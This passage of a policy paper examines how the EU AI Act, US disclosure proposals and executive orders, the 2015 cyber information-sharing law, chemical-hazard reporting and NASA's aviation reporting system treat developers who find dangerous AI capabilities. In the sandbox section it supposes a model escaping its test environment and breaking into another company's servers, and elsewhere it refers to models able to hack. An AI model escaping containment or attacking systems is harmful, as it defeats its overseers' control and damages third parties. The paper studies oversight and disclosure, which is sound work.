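The duties for model developers have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself and require changes to it. The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million, far above the maximum under SB 53. The Commission can fine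 developers for breaking the rules, ignoring its requests or answering them misleadingly.

Article 93 also lets the Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". As with the June order against Anthropic, the developer need not have broken any rule, but the EU procedure gives it more chance to respond. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer before requesting a measure, though it does not have to, and the Commission may close the matter if the developer makes binding commitments to reduce the risk. The developer can also challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU courts.

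On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler noted in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. According to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026), the Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had sent requests to more than thirty companies, and that some requests concerned safety and others copyright.

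Ten days later a journalist asked the Commission about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). No fine or recall involving a general-purpose model under these powers appears to have become public by early December 2026.

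The AI Office may struggle to check what it receives. Its unit for evaluating models had 36 staff in late July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The chairs of the code's safety chapter had endorsed a proposal to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 people.

### What protection the developer gets

Article 78 requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information that it obtains under the act. Officials may request only what they strictly need and must keep it secure. They may still exchange information with other authorities, issue warnings, and share confidential material with regulators outside the EU under agreements that guarantee adequate confidentiality. The AI Office could therefore warn hospitals about the example model's ability without publishing the report. The code requires the company to publish a summary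 if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, but it may remove sensitive details.

Confidentiality does not stop the Commission from using the report against the company that sent it. If the test results suggested that the developer had released the model without adequate safeguards, the Commission could rely on them when imposing a fine. The 2026 amendments limit the AI Office's use of information gathered under its new powers over AI products to the purposes of the act. That limit does not cover model reports, and even if it did, it would not prevent a fine under the act.

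The code's introduction states that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". This may reassure some companies, but it is a shared understanding among the signatories and does not bind a court. It also refers only to incidents, so it does not cover a capability described in a model report.

A developer may rely on the code to show that it has met its duties until the EU publishes a harmonised standard (an official technical standard). Under Article 55, as reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, only compliance with such a standard creates a legal presumption that the developer has met them. When the Commission sets a fine, it must take into account the commitments a company made under the code. These rules may reduce the risk or size of a fine, but they do not affect lawsuits by people the model has harmed.

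A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the act. Meta declined, citing "legal uncertainties", and its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. Meta must instead show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. In guidelines quoted by Kodama and Chen, the Commission warns that such companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. If the example developer had not signed, it would still have to test for serious risks, but it would have more room to argue about the form and detail of its report.

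The code gives its clearest protection from retaliation to outside evaluators. Signatories must give a suitable number of them free access to their most capable released models, and must not take legal action against them for testing or publishing what they find. The evaluators must meet conditions, such as following the company's disclosure procedure and not deliberately disrupting the service. The company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. This is a kind of conditional immunity for the people who test a developer's model, and it does not extend to the developer.

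### The regulatory sandbox

The act contains one immunity from fines, for participants in AI regulatory sandboxes. A sandbox is a supervised program in which a company develops or tests an AI system under a plan agreed with the authorities. Under Article 57(12), quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 57*, the authorities cannot fine a participant for infringing the act if it keeps to the plan and follows their guidance in good faith. The participant remains liable for any damage its experiments cause to others.

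Suppose a developer runs its hacking tests in a sandbox, and a model escapes and breaks into another company's servers. If the developer had followed the plan, it would pay no fine under the act, but the other company could still sue for its losses.

This immunity would probably not help the developer in the example. The sandboxes are for AI systems, meaning finished products or services, and the developer has only tested a model so far. The 2026 amendments allow the AI Office to create an EU-wide sandbox for systems that companies build on their own models, so a frontier developer could perhaps enter with a chatbot or a coding tool. But the AI Office does not have to create one, and smaller companies would get priority access. Member states have until August 2027 to open their own sandboxes.

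Even a developer admitted to the sandbox would be protected from the wrong risk, because the sandbox rule doesn't prevent lawsuits after release or an order to withhold the model. The government could still benefit, because officials supervising the tests would learn of the finding before release.

### Developers that would rather not know

Fear of lawsuits can discourage a developer from testing its model. Immunity for reports would reduce that fear but would leave the developer free not to test. Article 55 makes failing to test a violation in itself.

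The code also makes it harder to run a deliberately weak test. Testers must try at least as hard to draw out the model's abilities as likely attackers would. They must have suitable access to a version with the fewest safeguards, and enough time, which the code puts at at least 20 business days for most risks. Qualified outside evaluators must normally take part too, so the company's managers would not be the only people to see a worrying result. Exceptions apply if, for instance, the company cannot find suitable evaluators or the model is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed.

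Employees can also alert the authorities when a company keeps quiet. The AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers, and since August 2026 EU law has protected employees who report breaches of the act, provided their contracts are under EU law. For example, an engineer could tell officials that her managers had skipped a required test. The code also encourages companies not to retaliate against people who report systemic risks to the authorities, even if those people can't show that anyone broke a rule.

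A general duty also treats competitors more equally. If every developer has to report comparable tests, a company can no longer lawfully avoid attention by saying less than Anthropic did about Mythos, and officials can judge whether one company's model is unusually dangerous. Withholding immunity leaves developers open to lawsuits, which gives them a reason to add safeguards before release.

The strongest objection is that officials can enforce candour only as far as they can check it. A small team can see that a company has omitted a required test, but it is much harder to tell whether the testers stopped just before the model would have succeeded. Terms such as "appropriate" and "state of the art" leave room for dispute. Engineers may also suspect things that their results do not yet prove, and these suspicions could be as useful to the government as the results. But a company has good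 reason to let its lawyers remove them from a report when it knows that the office receiving it can also recommend a fine or a recall.

The duty also does little to encourage early reports. The example developer could send its results to the AI Office months before release and give hospitals and software makers time to prepare. But the act would not reward this, and an early report could bring questions that a competitor would avoid by waiting for the deadline. A developer might also release its model first in countries without such a duty, and the EU would then receive its report after criminals elsewhere had access.

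The duty to test is probably better than immunity at getting reluctant developers to look for dangerous capabilities, because immunity cannot force anyone to test. But the duty does much less to encourage a developer that already knows of a dangerous capability to report it early. The EU could keep the duty and add a limited protection for reports made well before release, for instance by barring the Commission from using them as evidence when it imposes a fine. The Commission could still restrict the model, and anyone the model harmed could still sue.

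## Voluntary reporting to governments, industry bodies and developers

The EU's duty to test produces a detailed report, but usually not until the developer releases the model. A developer can choose to warn people months earlier, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April 2026. In 2024 researchers published two proposals for handling such warnings. By the end of 2026 the United States had parts of both, but no law that clearly protected a developer that reported what its model could do. The closest, a 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks, would probably protect the example developer if it reported the three flaws, but not if it reported that its model could find more.

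### Coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities

A security researcher who finds a flaw in a program normally tells its maker in private and allows time for a repair before publishing. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, adapted this practice to AI models after interviewing 66 experts from governments, companies and research groups. They wanted people who can prepare for a dangerous capability to have as much time as possible before criminals learn of it or get hold of a model that has it. Their system has five steps:

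1. A finder discovers the capability. The finder may be the developer, an evaluator it has hired, an independent researcher or a government tester.
2. The finder reports it to a coordinator, preferably an office that Congress creates inside the US government.
3. The coordinator judges how serious the report is and sends it to the agency that leads on that kind of risk. For hacking, this would be the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in the Department of Homeland Security.
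4. The lead agency checks the finding and brings in other "defenders", meaning the agencies, AI companies and other organisations that can reduce the harm. The most serious cases go to the National Security Council.
5. The defenders act, for example by repairing software, protecting the model from theft or restricting who can use it.

A report would include the developer's full capability test results, the precautions it took and the computing power it used. It would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training methods, which a competitor or spy could exploit. The proposal estimates that an office of 15 people with an annual budget of about $8 million could handle 100 to 1,000 reports a year, most of which would at first come from five to ten companies.

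One of the proposal's two scenarios closely resembles the example finding. Partway through training a model, a company discovers that it is much better at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure, and tells the coordinator. The cybersecurity agency confirms the result and alerts the National Security Council, while the company tightens security around the model. Agencies then use the model to find flaws that need repair. A year later a hostile country builds a similar model, but its attacks achieve little.

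The example developer could do the same, reporting the model's general ability as well as the three flaws. But a year may be too long. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was only about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, and hospitals often take longer than that to replace old systems.

The choice of coordinator also matters more than it seemed to in 2024. One candidate was the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which was then collecting test results under an executive order by President Biden. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A developer would probably hesitate to send the bureau a candid report now, given the export controls that the department imposed on Anthropic in June 2026. Another candidate was the US AI Safety Institute. O'Brien and colleagues thought companies might have fewer concerns about reporting to it because it had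 no regulatory powers.

The proposal recommends that reporting should not expose companies to "regulatory liability", but the specific protections it lists cover trade secrets, reputation and the handling of sensitive information. For liability, it suggests modelling new legislation on the 2015 information-sharing act. Its first choice is mandatory reporting, with a voluntary system as the fallback. Under a voluntary system, an agency could sign a contract with each developer promising to use the information only in agreed ways, as far as the law allows. Such a contract might reassure the example developer about the agency that signed it, but it would not stop the hospital from suing.

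### Developers' reasons for keeping quiet

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) paid more attention to why companies might refuse to take part. In its proposed system, governments receive information about how a developer builds and uses its models, what risks it has found and how it controls them. Other developers and independent experts receive only the information about risks and controls. Developers must submit their own reports to receive any from others.

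Evidence that a model can find and exploit software flaws falls in the shared category, so the example developer's competitors would learn what the developer had found. They could check their own models for the same ability, but they might also take the report as proof that the ability is achievable and train for it.

The paper identifies four worries that developers have about reporting and suggests a remedy for each.

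| Developer's worry | Proposed remedy | Likely effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Competitors exploit commercial information | Give technical details only to governments, and perhaps only to some agencies | Protects the training methods, but competitors still learn what the model can do |
| The report damages the company's reputation | Remove the company's name from reports to other developers and experts | Weak, because few companies could have built such a model |
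| The report leads to lawsuits or penalties | Create a statutory safe harbour for liability that arises from taking part | Protects the report, but probably not a careless release |
| Competitors stay silent | Have developers commit together and pay deposits, which they get back by taking part in good faith | Useful if all the leading developers join |

Companies could adopt three of these remedies by themselves, but only a legislature can create the safe harbour. Kolt and colleagues also warn that a legal duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. If a government makes reporting compulsory, they recommend penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

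When a developer should report is an open question. A deadline set some days before release is easy to apply, but a developer might not have chosen a release date. A deadline counted from when a model reaches a capability threshold would bring the warning sooner, if developers and officials could agree on the threshold.

### Industry sharing, company promises and government testing

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In 2024 companies were still reluctant to share test results with each other, because they feared leaks and did not know whether antitrust law allowed it. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The example finding would count as a worrying capability. The exchanges are confidential, so outsiders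 cannot judge how much the members tell each other.

A warning between companies may also reach the government, as Amazon's warning about the Fable jailbreak did.

Several developers have promised to inform governments directly. In July 2023, leading companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including to share information about risks and dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024 committed the company to notifying the US government if a model needed stronger protections than the company's standard ones at the time. Google DeepMind said in its policy of February 2025 that it aimed to share information with authorities if a model posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The example developer could argue it had nothing to report under wording like Google's, because it had kept the model on isolated computers.

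A company can usually rewrite such a policy, although SB 53's ban on misleading statements gives a published promise some legal force in California.

Government testing relies less on what a company says about its own models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first of these in August 2024, giving the institute access to major new models before and after release. This access may let officials find a hacking ability that the company has played down or missed.

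But the center is part of the Commerce Department, and cooperating with government testers doesn't protect a developer from action by the rest of the government. The department restricted Fable even though US officials had helped test its safeguards.

### The executive order of June 2026

The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told officials to design a voluntary framework for AI developers within 60 days. Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests of hacking ability. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The government helps choose those partners, who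 use the early access to strengthen critical infrastructure.

The order also created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, where AI companies and infrastructure operators can coordinate to find software flaws and distribute fixes. The example developer could send its three flaws there and ask the NSA to assess the model. These channels cover much of what O'Brien and colleagues wanted for hacking capabilities. They would not help a developer whose model could design a dangerous biological virus, because the order defines covered models only by their cyber capabilities.

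The order requires appropriate terms on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and the government's use of the model. It does not grant immunity or bar anyone from using a developer's disclosures as evidence. It leaves every agency's legal powers intact and gives companies no rights they can enforce in court. Its section on frontier models states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing, but ten days later Commerce imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic under export law.

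Officials finished the framework by the deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). They presented it to several large technology companies on 4 August. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that officials had no plans to publish it. The companies at the meeting accepted the arrangement, but the public and much of the industry still did not know the thresholds or who was on the list of trusted partners, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

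This secrecy makes the framework hard to assess. It may contain stronger protections than the order, though no executive framework could stop a private lawsuit without support from a statute. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that companies left out of the briefing could face a complicated choice about whether to join. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) described the order as voluntary in form but with mandatory implications. A developer may reasonably wonder how officials would treat a company that declined to join.

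### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act to encourage companies to share information about cyberattacks with the government and each other. The Act protects the sharing of "cyber threat indicators" and of defensive measures. It combines several kinds of legal protection that SB 53 and the EU's rules lack:

- Nobody can sue a private company for sharing an indicator in the way the Act prescribes.
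- Companies can exchange indicators for cybersecurity purposes without breaking antitrust law.
- Federal, state and local agencies must withhold shared indicators from freedom-of-information requests.
- Sharing an indicator with the federal government does not waive legal privilege or trade secret protection.
- Governments may not use a shared indicator to regulate a company's lawful activities or take enforcement action over them.

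The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024) protects the company from lawsuits only over the act of sharing an indicator. It would not prevent the hospital from suing over a careless release, and it does not expressly stop the hospital's lawyers from demanding the company's own copy of the report.

The limit on regulators is more unusual. On its face, it could prevent an agency from using a shared indicator to justify an order against a developer that had broken no law. But indicators may inform regulations that specifically concern cybersecurity, and officials may use them to respond to a specific threat of death or serious economic harm. The U.S. Code also lets prosecutors use indicators in cases under several criminal laws, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, so a developer that reported a break-in by its own model could be giving prosecutors evidence for a hacking case.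 The limit applies only to what the company shared, so it would not have stopped Commerce from acting on Amazon's account of the Fable jailbreak.

### Whether a capability is a cyber threat indicator

According to the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), a cyber threat indicator is information "necessary to describe or identify" a security vulnerability, a method of exploiting one or any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, among other things. The three flaws in the example are vulnerabilities, and the way the model combined them is a method of exploiting them, so the developer could share both under the Act.

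The model's general ability fits poorly with the Act's definition of a cybersecurity threat, which is an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm a system or its data. An ability is not an action, and the developer had authorised its own tests. The test scores are also not needed to describe any of the flaws.

A court would probably reject the more literal argument that a model's hacking ability is itself a vulnerability under the Act. The Act defines a vulnerability as "any attribute of hardware, software, process, or procedure" that could help defeat a security control. A model is software, and its hacking ability is an attribute that could help defeat the controls on other computers. But on this reading every hacking tool would be a vulnerability, whereas the term normally refers to a weakness in the system under attack. A cautious developer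 would not rely on this argument.

The developer could share many sample attacks as methods of exploitation and let officials infer how capable the model was. That might protect the samples, but officials would still lack the success rates and the comparison with human specialists, which show how urgently hospitals need to act.

The antitrust exemption has a similar gap. It covers exchanges that help prevent, investigate or reduce a cybersecurity threat, and the Act does not permit competitors to exchange information about future competitive planning. Two developers could safely compare software flaws, but the exemption would be less likely to cover a discussion of what their unreleased models could do and when to release them.

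### Where to send an indicator, and for how long the Act will last

A company must generally use the Department of Homeland Security's process to be protected from lawsuits over sharing an indicator electronically with the federal government. The president can designate another agency to run a second process, but not the Defense Department or the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department. A developer that sent its findings only to the NSA under the June 2026 framework might therefore lose the protection, even for the three flaws. Homeland Security's automated process also passes indicators to a fixed group of agencies, so a developer that used it could not keep its report from the Commerce Department, which issued the June order.

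The Act was in force in early December 2026 but was due to expire on 11 December. Its original ten-year term ended in 2025, and Congress has since renewed it for short periods, with some lapses. The latest extension came in a stopgap funding bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

*Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reported that 35 business groups had asked Congress to renew the Act for another ten years, partly because AI systems can now find and exploit flaws so quickly. The House version of the annual defence bill included the extension and the Senate version did not. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants any long-term renewal to include a provision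 on free speech. Information that companies share before the Act expires keeps its protection, but a developer planning a report for January could not be sure the report would be protected.

Even a permanent renewal would leave the definition unchanged. Congress could make a small change to the text by adding a model's tested ability to attack computers to the list of indicators, but this would not cover capabilities in biology or chemistry.

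### Outside researchers

People outside the company may also discover a dangerous capability, usually after release. They face a different legal risk, because a developer's terms of service may forbid the tests they need to run. The developer could close their accounts or sue them.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to make two commitments. The legal commitment is not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the company's rules for disclosing flaws. The technical commitment protects these researchers from losing their accounts. A company could let an independent body such as a university approve researchers in advance, or offer a fair appeal to those it suspends. Without either safeguard, a company could favour researchers who are unlikely to embarrass it.

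HackerOne's framework of January 2026 sets out standard terms that companies can adopt for good-faith AI research. A company that signs up treats such research as authorised, agrees not to take legal action over it and relaxes any terms of service that would forbid it. The company also agrees to support researchers if someone else brings a claim over that research. The framework applies only to systems that the company owns or controls.

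A company's promise not to sue researchers binds only that company. Suppose a company builds a coding assistant on another company's model, and a researcher testing the assistant gets it to break into a copy of a commercial database program. The assistant's maker has promised not to sue her, but the model's developer can still close her account, and the database company can claim that she breached its licence. The promise may help her if prosecutors investigate, because access that the owner has permitted is not unauthorised, but the assistant's maker can permit access only to its own systems.

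Some findings carry legal risk for researchers regardless of what companies promise. O'Brien and colleagues note that a researcher who draws nuclear secrets out of a model could face penalties under the Atomic Energy Act or the Espionage Act. They propose that the coordinator protect whistleblowers from retaliation, and they ask developers to give outsiders a clear way to report capabilities as well as ordinary flaws.

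A plaintiff could use a researcher's report, like the developer's own letter to the government, as evidence of what the developer knew. Neither HackerOne's terms nor Longpre's proposal protects the developer from this.

### Selective reporting

The main advantage of a voluntary report is speed. The example developer could call officials on the day of the test instead of waiting for release. It could also share its suspicions, answer questions and let government engineers try the model. Companies are more likely to do this with people they trust, and they may be franker with a body that has no enforcement powers than with a regulator.

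The main disadvantage is that the developer chooses what to report. It can look responsible by reporting the three flaws while saying nothing about the capability used to find them. The 2015 Act would encourage this, since it protects reports of flaws much more clearly than reports of capabilities. A developer may also report a capability when the publicity would help sell a security product, and keep quiet when reporting would delay a launch. Independent evidence supported much of what Anthropic announced about Mythos Preview, but it cannot show what other developers had found and not reported.

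The intrusions of summer 2026 suggest that selective reporting is a real risk, because Meta and Google confirmed theirs only after press reports. The victims of those intrusions might have complained, but a company can hide a capability without anyone outside noticing.

Voluntary channels are most useful for learning early about dangerous capabilities from developers that are willing to report them. They are a poor way to find out what the whole industry can do, because officials cannot tell whether a company that reports nothing has found nothing or has chosen not to report. Independent testing reduces that uncertainty, but under current US agreements developers can also decline testing.

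## Older duties and immunities: chemical hazards and aviation safety

Two American systems collect warnings about hazards in other industries. Since 1977 chemical companies have had to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) about evidence that a product is dangerous, even though making the product is lawful. Since 1976 pilots and other aviation workers have been able to report mistakes and hazards to NASA, and those who do can often avoid a penalty.

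A duty like the one on chemical companies would cover the example finding quite well, but it would give the developer no protection. The aviation program protects the people who use it, partly by keeping them anonymous. Perhaps a dozen companies are able to build such a model, so a developer that reported one could hardly stay anonymous.

### The duty to report a substantial risk

Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) in 1976. According to *Toxic Substances*, a history by former EPA managers (Auer, Kover and colleagues, 2016), Section 8(e) of the act responded to a worry that manufacturers were slow to disclose dangers. One example was evidence that vinyl chloride, used to make plastic, gave workers a rare liver cancer.

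The duty applies to anyone who makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical commercially. If they obtain information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment, they must tell the EPA immediately, unless they know the agency already has the information. EPA guidance, which is not binding, sets a deadline of 30 calendar days.

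The information does not have to prove that the risk exists. EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) explains that reasonable support for a conclusion usually comes before the conclusion. A company should consider how serious the effect is and how likely it is to occur. The more serious the effect, the less weight it should give to whether anyone is exposed. For cancer and birth defects the agency presumes exposure, so a company that finds a significant increase in tumours in an animal study should consider reporting it at once. It should not carry out an exhaustive assessment first or weigh the risk against the chemical's economic benefits.

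The 1991 notice also covers chemicals still in research and development. If tests of such a chemical show serious toxic effects, the company should not dismiss the results just because it believes nobody is exposed. The example developer is in a similar position, with an unreleased model on isolated computers. Under a similar duty for AI, it could not wait until release to report the finding or argue that the closed network removed the risk. Officials would hear about the finding within about a month of the test, whereas California might wait three months for a summary and the EU until release.

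The penalty for late reporting grows daily. The EPA could seek $25,000 for each day of a violation before 30 January 1997 and up to $27,500 for each day after that, and the rate has since risen with inflation. At $27,500 a day, a company that reported a year late could owe about $10 million, ten times the maximum for a violation of SB 53. A knowing and wilful violation can also be a crime, to which the Justice Department's self-disclosure policy could apply.

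Section 8(e) offers the company nothing in return for a timely report. The EPA can use the report to restrict the chemical, and people who believe the chemical injured them can use the report in court.

### No general duty to test

The duty covers only information that a company obtains and does not require it to look for more. But the EPA treats a company as knowing what a prudent person in its position could reasonably be expected to know, and does not excuse negligence or deliberate avoidance. A manager who told the laboratory not to send him its results would still be responsible for them. However, a company that never ran the study would usually have nothing to report.

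For most of the act's history, the EPA found it hard to make companies run studies. The agency generally needed some evidence that a chemical might be dangerous before it could order tests, a requirement Wagner called a "Catch 22" in a 2004 law journal article. Manufacturers had challenged test requirements by arguing that the EPA had too little evidence. Wagner suggested that this might help explain why no toxicity information existed for 80 percent of the roughly 45,000 products on the market before 1984. Congress's audit office found that companies generally did not test new chemicals voluntarily before submitting them for review (GAO 2005). In 2016 Congress made it easier for the EPA to order tests.

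A duty to report can also discourage testing. The EU's AI Act reduces this problem by making tests compulsory. Wagner described another solution, in which regulators assume the worst until a company shows otherwise. When the EPA estimates the risk from many carcinogens, it assumes that even the smallest dose does some harm. Further research can then only help the manufacturer, and companies have funded much of it. A government could similarly presume that any untested model above a certain size is dangerous. Developers would then have a reason to test, but they would mainly look for evidence of safety, so officials would still need a way to judge how thorough the testing had been.

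### What the EPA did with the reports

By 2016 the EPA had received more than 20,000 substantial-risk reports, according to Auer and colleagues. They covered toxicity tests, contaminated products, and deaths and injuries among workers. In the late 1990s such reports first drew the agency's attention to PFOS, a chemical in stain repellents. New studies had found PFOS in people and wildlife around the world and shown serious effects in animals. The US manufacturer agreed to stop making it after talks with the agency, and the EPA then strictly limited the use of some 270 related chemicals. Auer and colleagues were describing their own agency's work, but these events are good evidence that a duty to report can reveal a hazard before a regulator looks for it.

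Other reports seem to have had little effect. The Intercept (2021) reported that the EPA had withheld substantial-risk reports on 1,240 chemicals from the public. EPA staff said that chemical assessments had left out studies from these reports and might have reached the wrong conclusions as a result. The agency replied that it routinely used all the studies companies submitted, but acknowledged that its internal database of the reports was hard to use.

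Confidentiality also limits what outsiders can learn. According to a review summarised by the environmental group EDF, companies made confidentiality claims in more than a quarter of substantial-risk notices. In 80 percent of those cases, the company claimed the chemical's identity as confidential, so a reader could learn that a chemical caused birth defects in rats without learning which one. In an equivalent AI report, a company might state that an unnamed model could break into unnamed software. That would protect the company's secrets and give attackers little help, but it would also be of little use to a hospital trying to protect its systems.

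### The Compliance Audit Program of 1991

By 1991 the EPA suspected that companies were holding many studies they should have reported. In recent enforcement cases, some companies had discounted serious results through a "weight-of-the-evidence" assessment, which weighs a worrying study against more reassuring ones. Companies complained that the agency had changed its interpretation of the law, which it denied. They also argued that the penalties discouraged them from searching their own files. A company that found a ten-year-old study would have had to report ten years of daily violations.

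On 1 February 1991 the EPA offered a one-time settlement called the Compliance Audit Program. A company that joined had to search its files and submit every study it should already have reported. It would pay $15,000 for each study involving effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to $1 million in total. In exchange, the EPA gave up all other civil claims over the late reporting of those studies. The agency warned that it would actively pursue violations by companies that did not join.

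The first version required companies to agree that each late study was a violation. In April the EPA dropped this requirement and extended the deadlines. Companies still paid the fixed sum but neither admitted nor denied a violation. This left plaintiffs' lawyers without an admission to quote in court, although they could still use the studies as evidence.

More than 100 companies took part, submitting over 10,000 studies and paying roughly $20 million in total. Several reached the $1 million cap, which took 167 studies at the lower rate. Every further study was free, so the companies with the most to report had no financial reason to leave any out.

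A later settlement with Hewlett-Packard had a similar effect on a smaller scale. The company agreed to audit its facilities for violations of several parts of the act, and the settlement capped its liability for the whole audit at $600,000. It turned in nine substantial-risk reports. EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results* estimates that each would have led to a million-dollar enforcement action without the cap.

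These results show that a predictable, limited penalty can get companies to disclose a large amount of information they had withheld. They also show how poorly the duty had worked until then, since companies had withheld thousands of studies for up to 14 years. The program appealed to companies only because they already had a duty to report and faced high penalties for breaking it. If Congress created a duty to report dangerous capabilities, it could include a similar amnesty for findings already in developers' files.

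### DuPont and PFOA

The chemical company DuPont had used PFOA since 1951 to make Teflon products at its Washington Works plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. In 1981 it studied pregnant workers and their babies and obtained the first direct human evidence that PFOA crosses the placenta. In 1987 it learned that PFOA in the drinking water of nearby homes exceeded its own safety guideline, and it confirmed this in 1988 and 1991. It did not report these results to the EPA.

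In 1997, the EPA used its powers under a hazardous waste permit to ask DuPont for "known toxicological information" about PFOA, but DuPont's reply left out the 1981 placenta data. The EPA received the data on 6 March 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained company documents while suing DuPont on behalf of local residents.

The EPA filed complaints against DuPont in July and December 2004. On 14 December 2005 it announced that DuPont would pay $10.25 million, which the EPA (2005) described as the largest civil administrative penalty it had obtained under a federal environmental law. DuPont also agreed to spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. The settlement covered eight alleged violations, seven of them under section 8(e).

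The penalty was far below the theoretical maximum. In a memo explaining the settlement, the EPA calculated that the missing placenta data alone could have cost DuPont $183.8 million, based on 7,204 days of silence. The agency expected to win in court but saw several ways in which a judge might cut the penalty:

- DuPont planned to argue that the 1981 data merely confirmed animal results it had already submitted. If the judge agreed that the omission had not directly disrupted the EPA's work, the agency's own penalty policy would reduce the maximum to $6.1 million.
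- A five-year time limit applies to civil penalties. Depending on how the judge applied it, the maximum could fall to $16.6 million, or the agency might be unable to bring the claim at all.
- DuPont had joined the 1991 audit program and signed its settlement in 1996. It claimed that the EPA had waived enforcement over environmental contamination as part of the program, which threatened the claim about drinking water.

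The agency itself caused the last of these problems. Over five years it had issued notices, letters, waivers and amendments about the audit program, and these left companies unsure what they still had to report. The judge wrote that she was having "great difficulty making sense of" the documents. A legislature that offers an amnesty for old findings should therefore state clearly that the duty to report new ones continues.

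The case may still have deterred other companies. The EPA said that substantial-risk reports increased significantly after the first complaint, and that companies also sent useful information that fell short of the legal threshold. It is less clear that the case deterred DuPont, which later paid $3.3 million to settle another case over failing to report possible health risks, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

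Detection was the weakest part of the system. The EPA learned of the most important data almost 20 years late, and only because a private lawsuit had forced DuPont to hand over its files. Outsiders could measure PFOA in blood and drinking water, but a hacking ability in an unreleased model leaves no such trace, so a developer that ignored a similar duty might be even harder to catch unless an employee spoke out.

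### Why NASA receives pilots' reports

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what the controller had cleared them to do. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

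The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots and enforces the flying rules, started a reporting program in 1975. Pilots hesitated to describe their own mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licenses. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which had long experience in aviation research and no power to discipline pilots, to collect the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976 and accepts reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others.

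NASA handles a report as follows:

1. The reporter describes what happened and gives a name and contact details on a separate identification strip.
2. Analysts read the report to see whether it describes an urgent hazard, an accident or a crime.
3. If something is unclear, an analyst may telephone the reporter.
4. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the reporter as proof of filing, without keeping a copy.
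5. It removes the names of people and organisations, and removes or blurs dates, times and other details that could identify someone.
6. It adds selected reports to a public database and sends alerts about urgent hazards to those who can correct them, such as an airport or an aircraft manufacturer.

Once analysts have returned the identification strip, NASA no longer has the reporter's name and cannot reveal it, even under pressure. The disadvantage is that the analysts can no longer ask the reporter further questions.

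### The limited immunity

A reporter receives two kinds of legal protection. One is a use restriction. Under federal aviation regulations, the FAA may not use a report, or information derived from it, in an enforcement action unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. H.R. 9477, a 2026 bill on AI incidents, would give developers the same kind of protection.

The FAA may still learn of a violation from another source, such as radar records or an air traffic controller. It can then find that the pilot broke a rule and keep the finding on record. But it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

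- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot lacked the necessary competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
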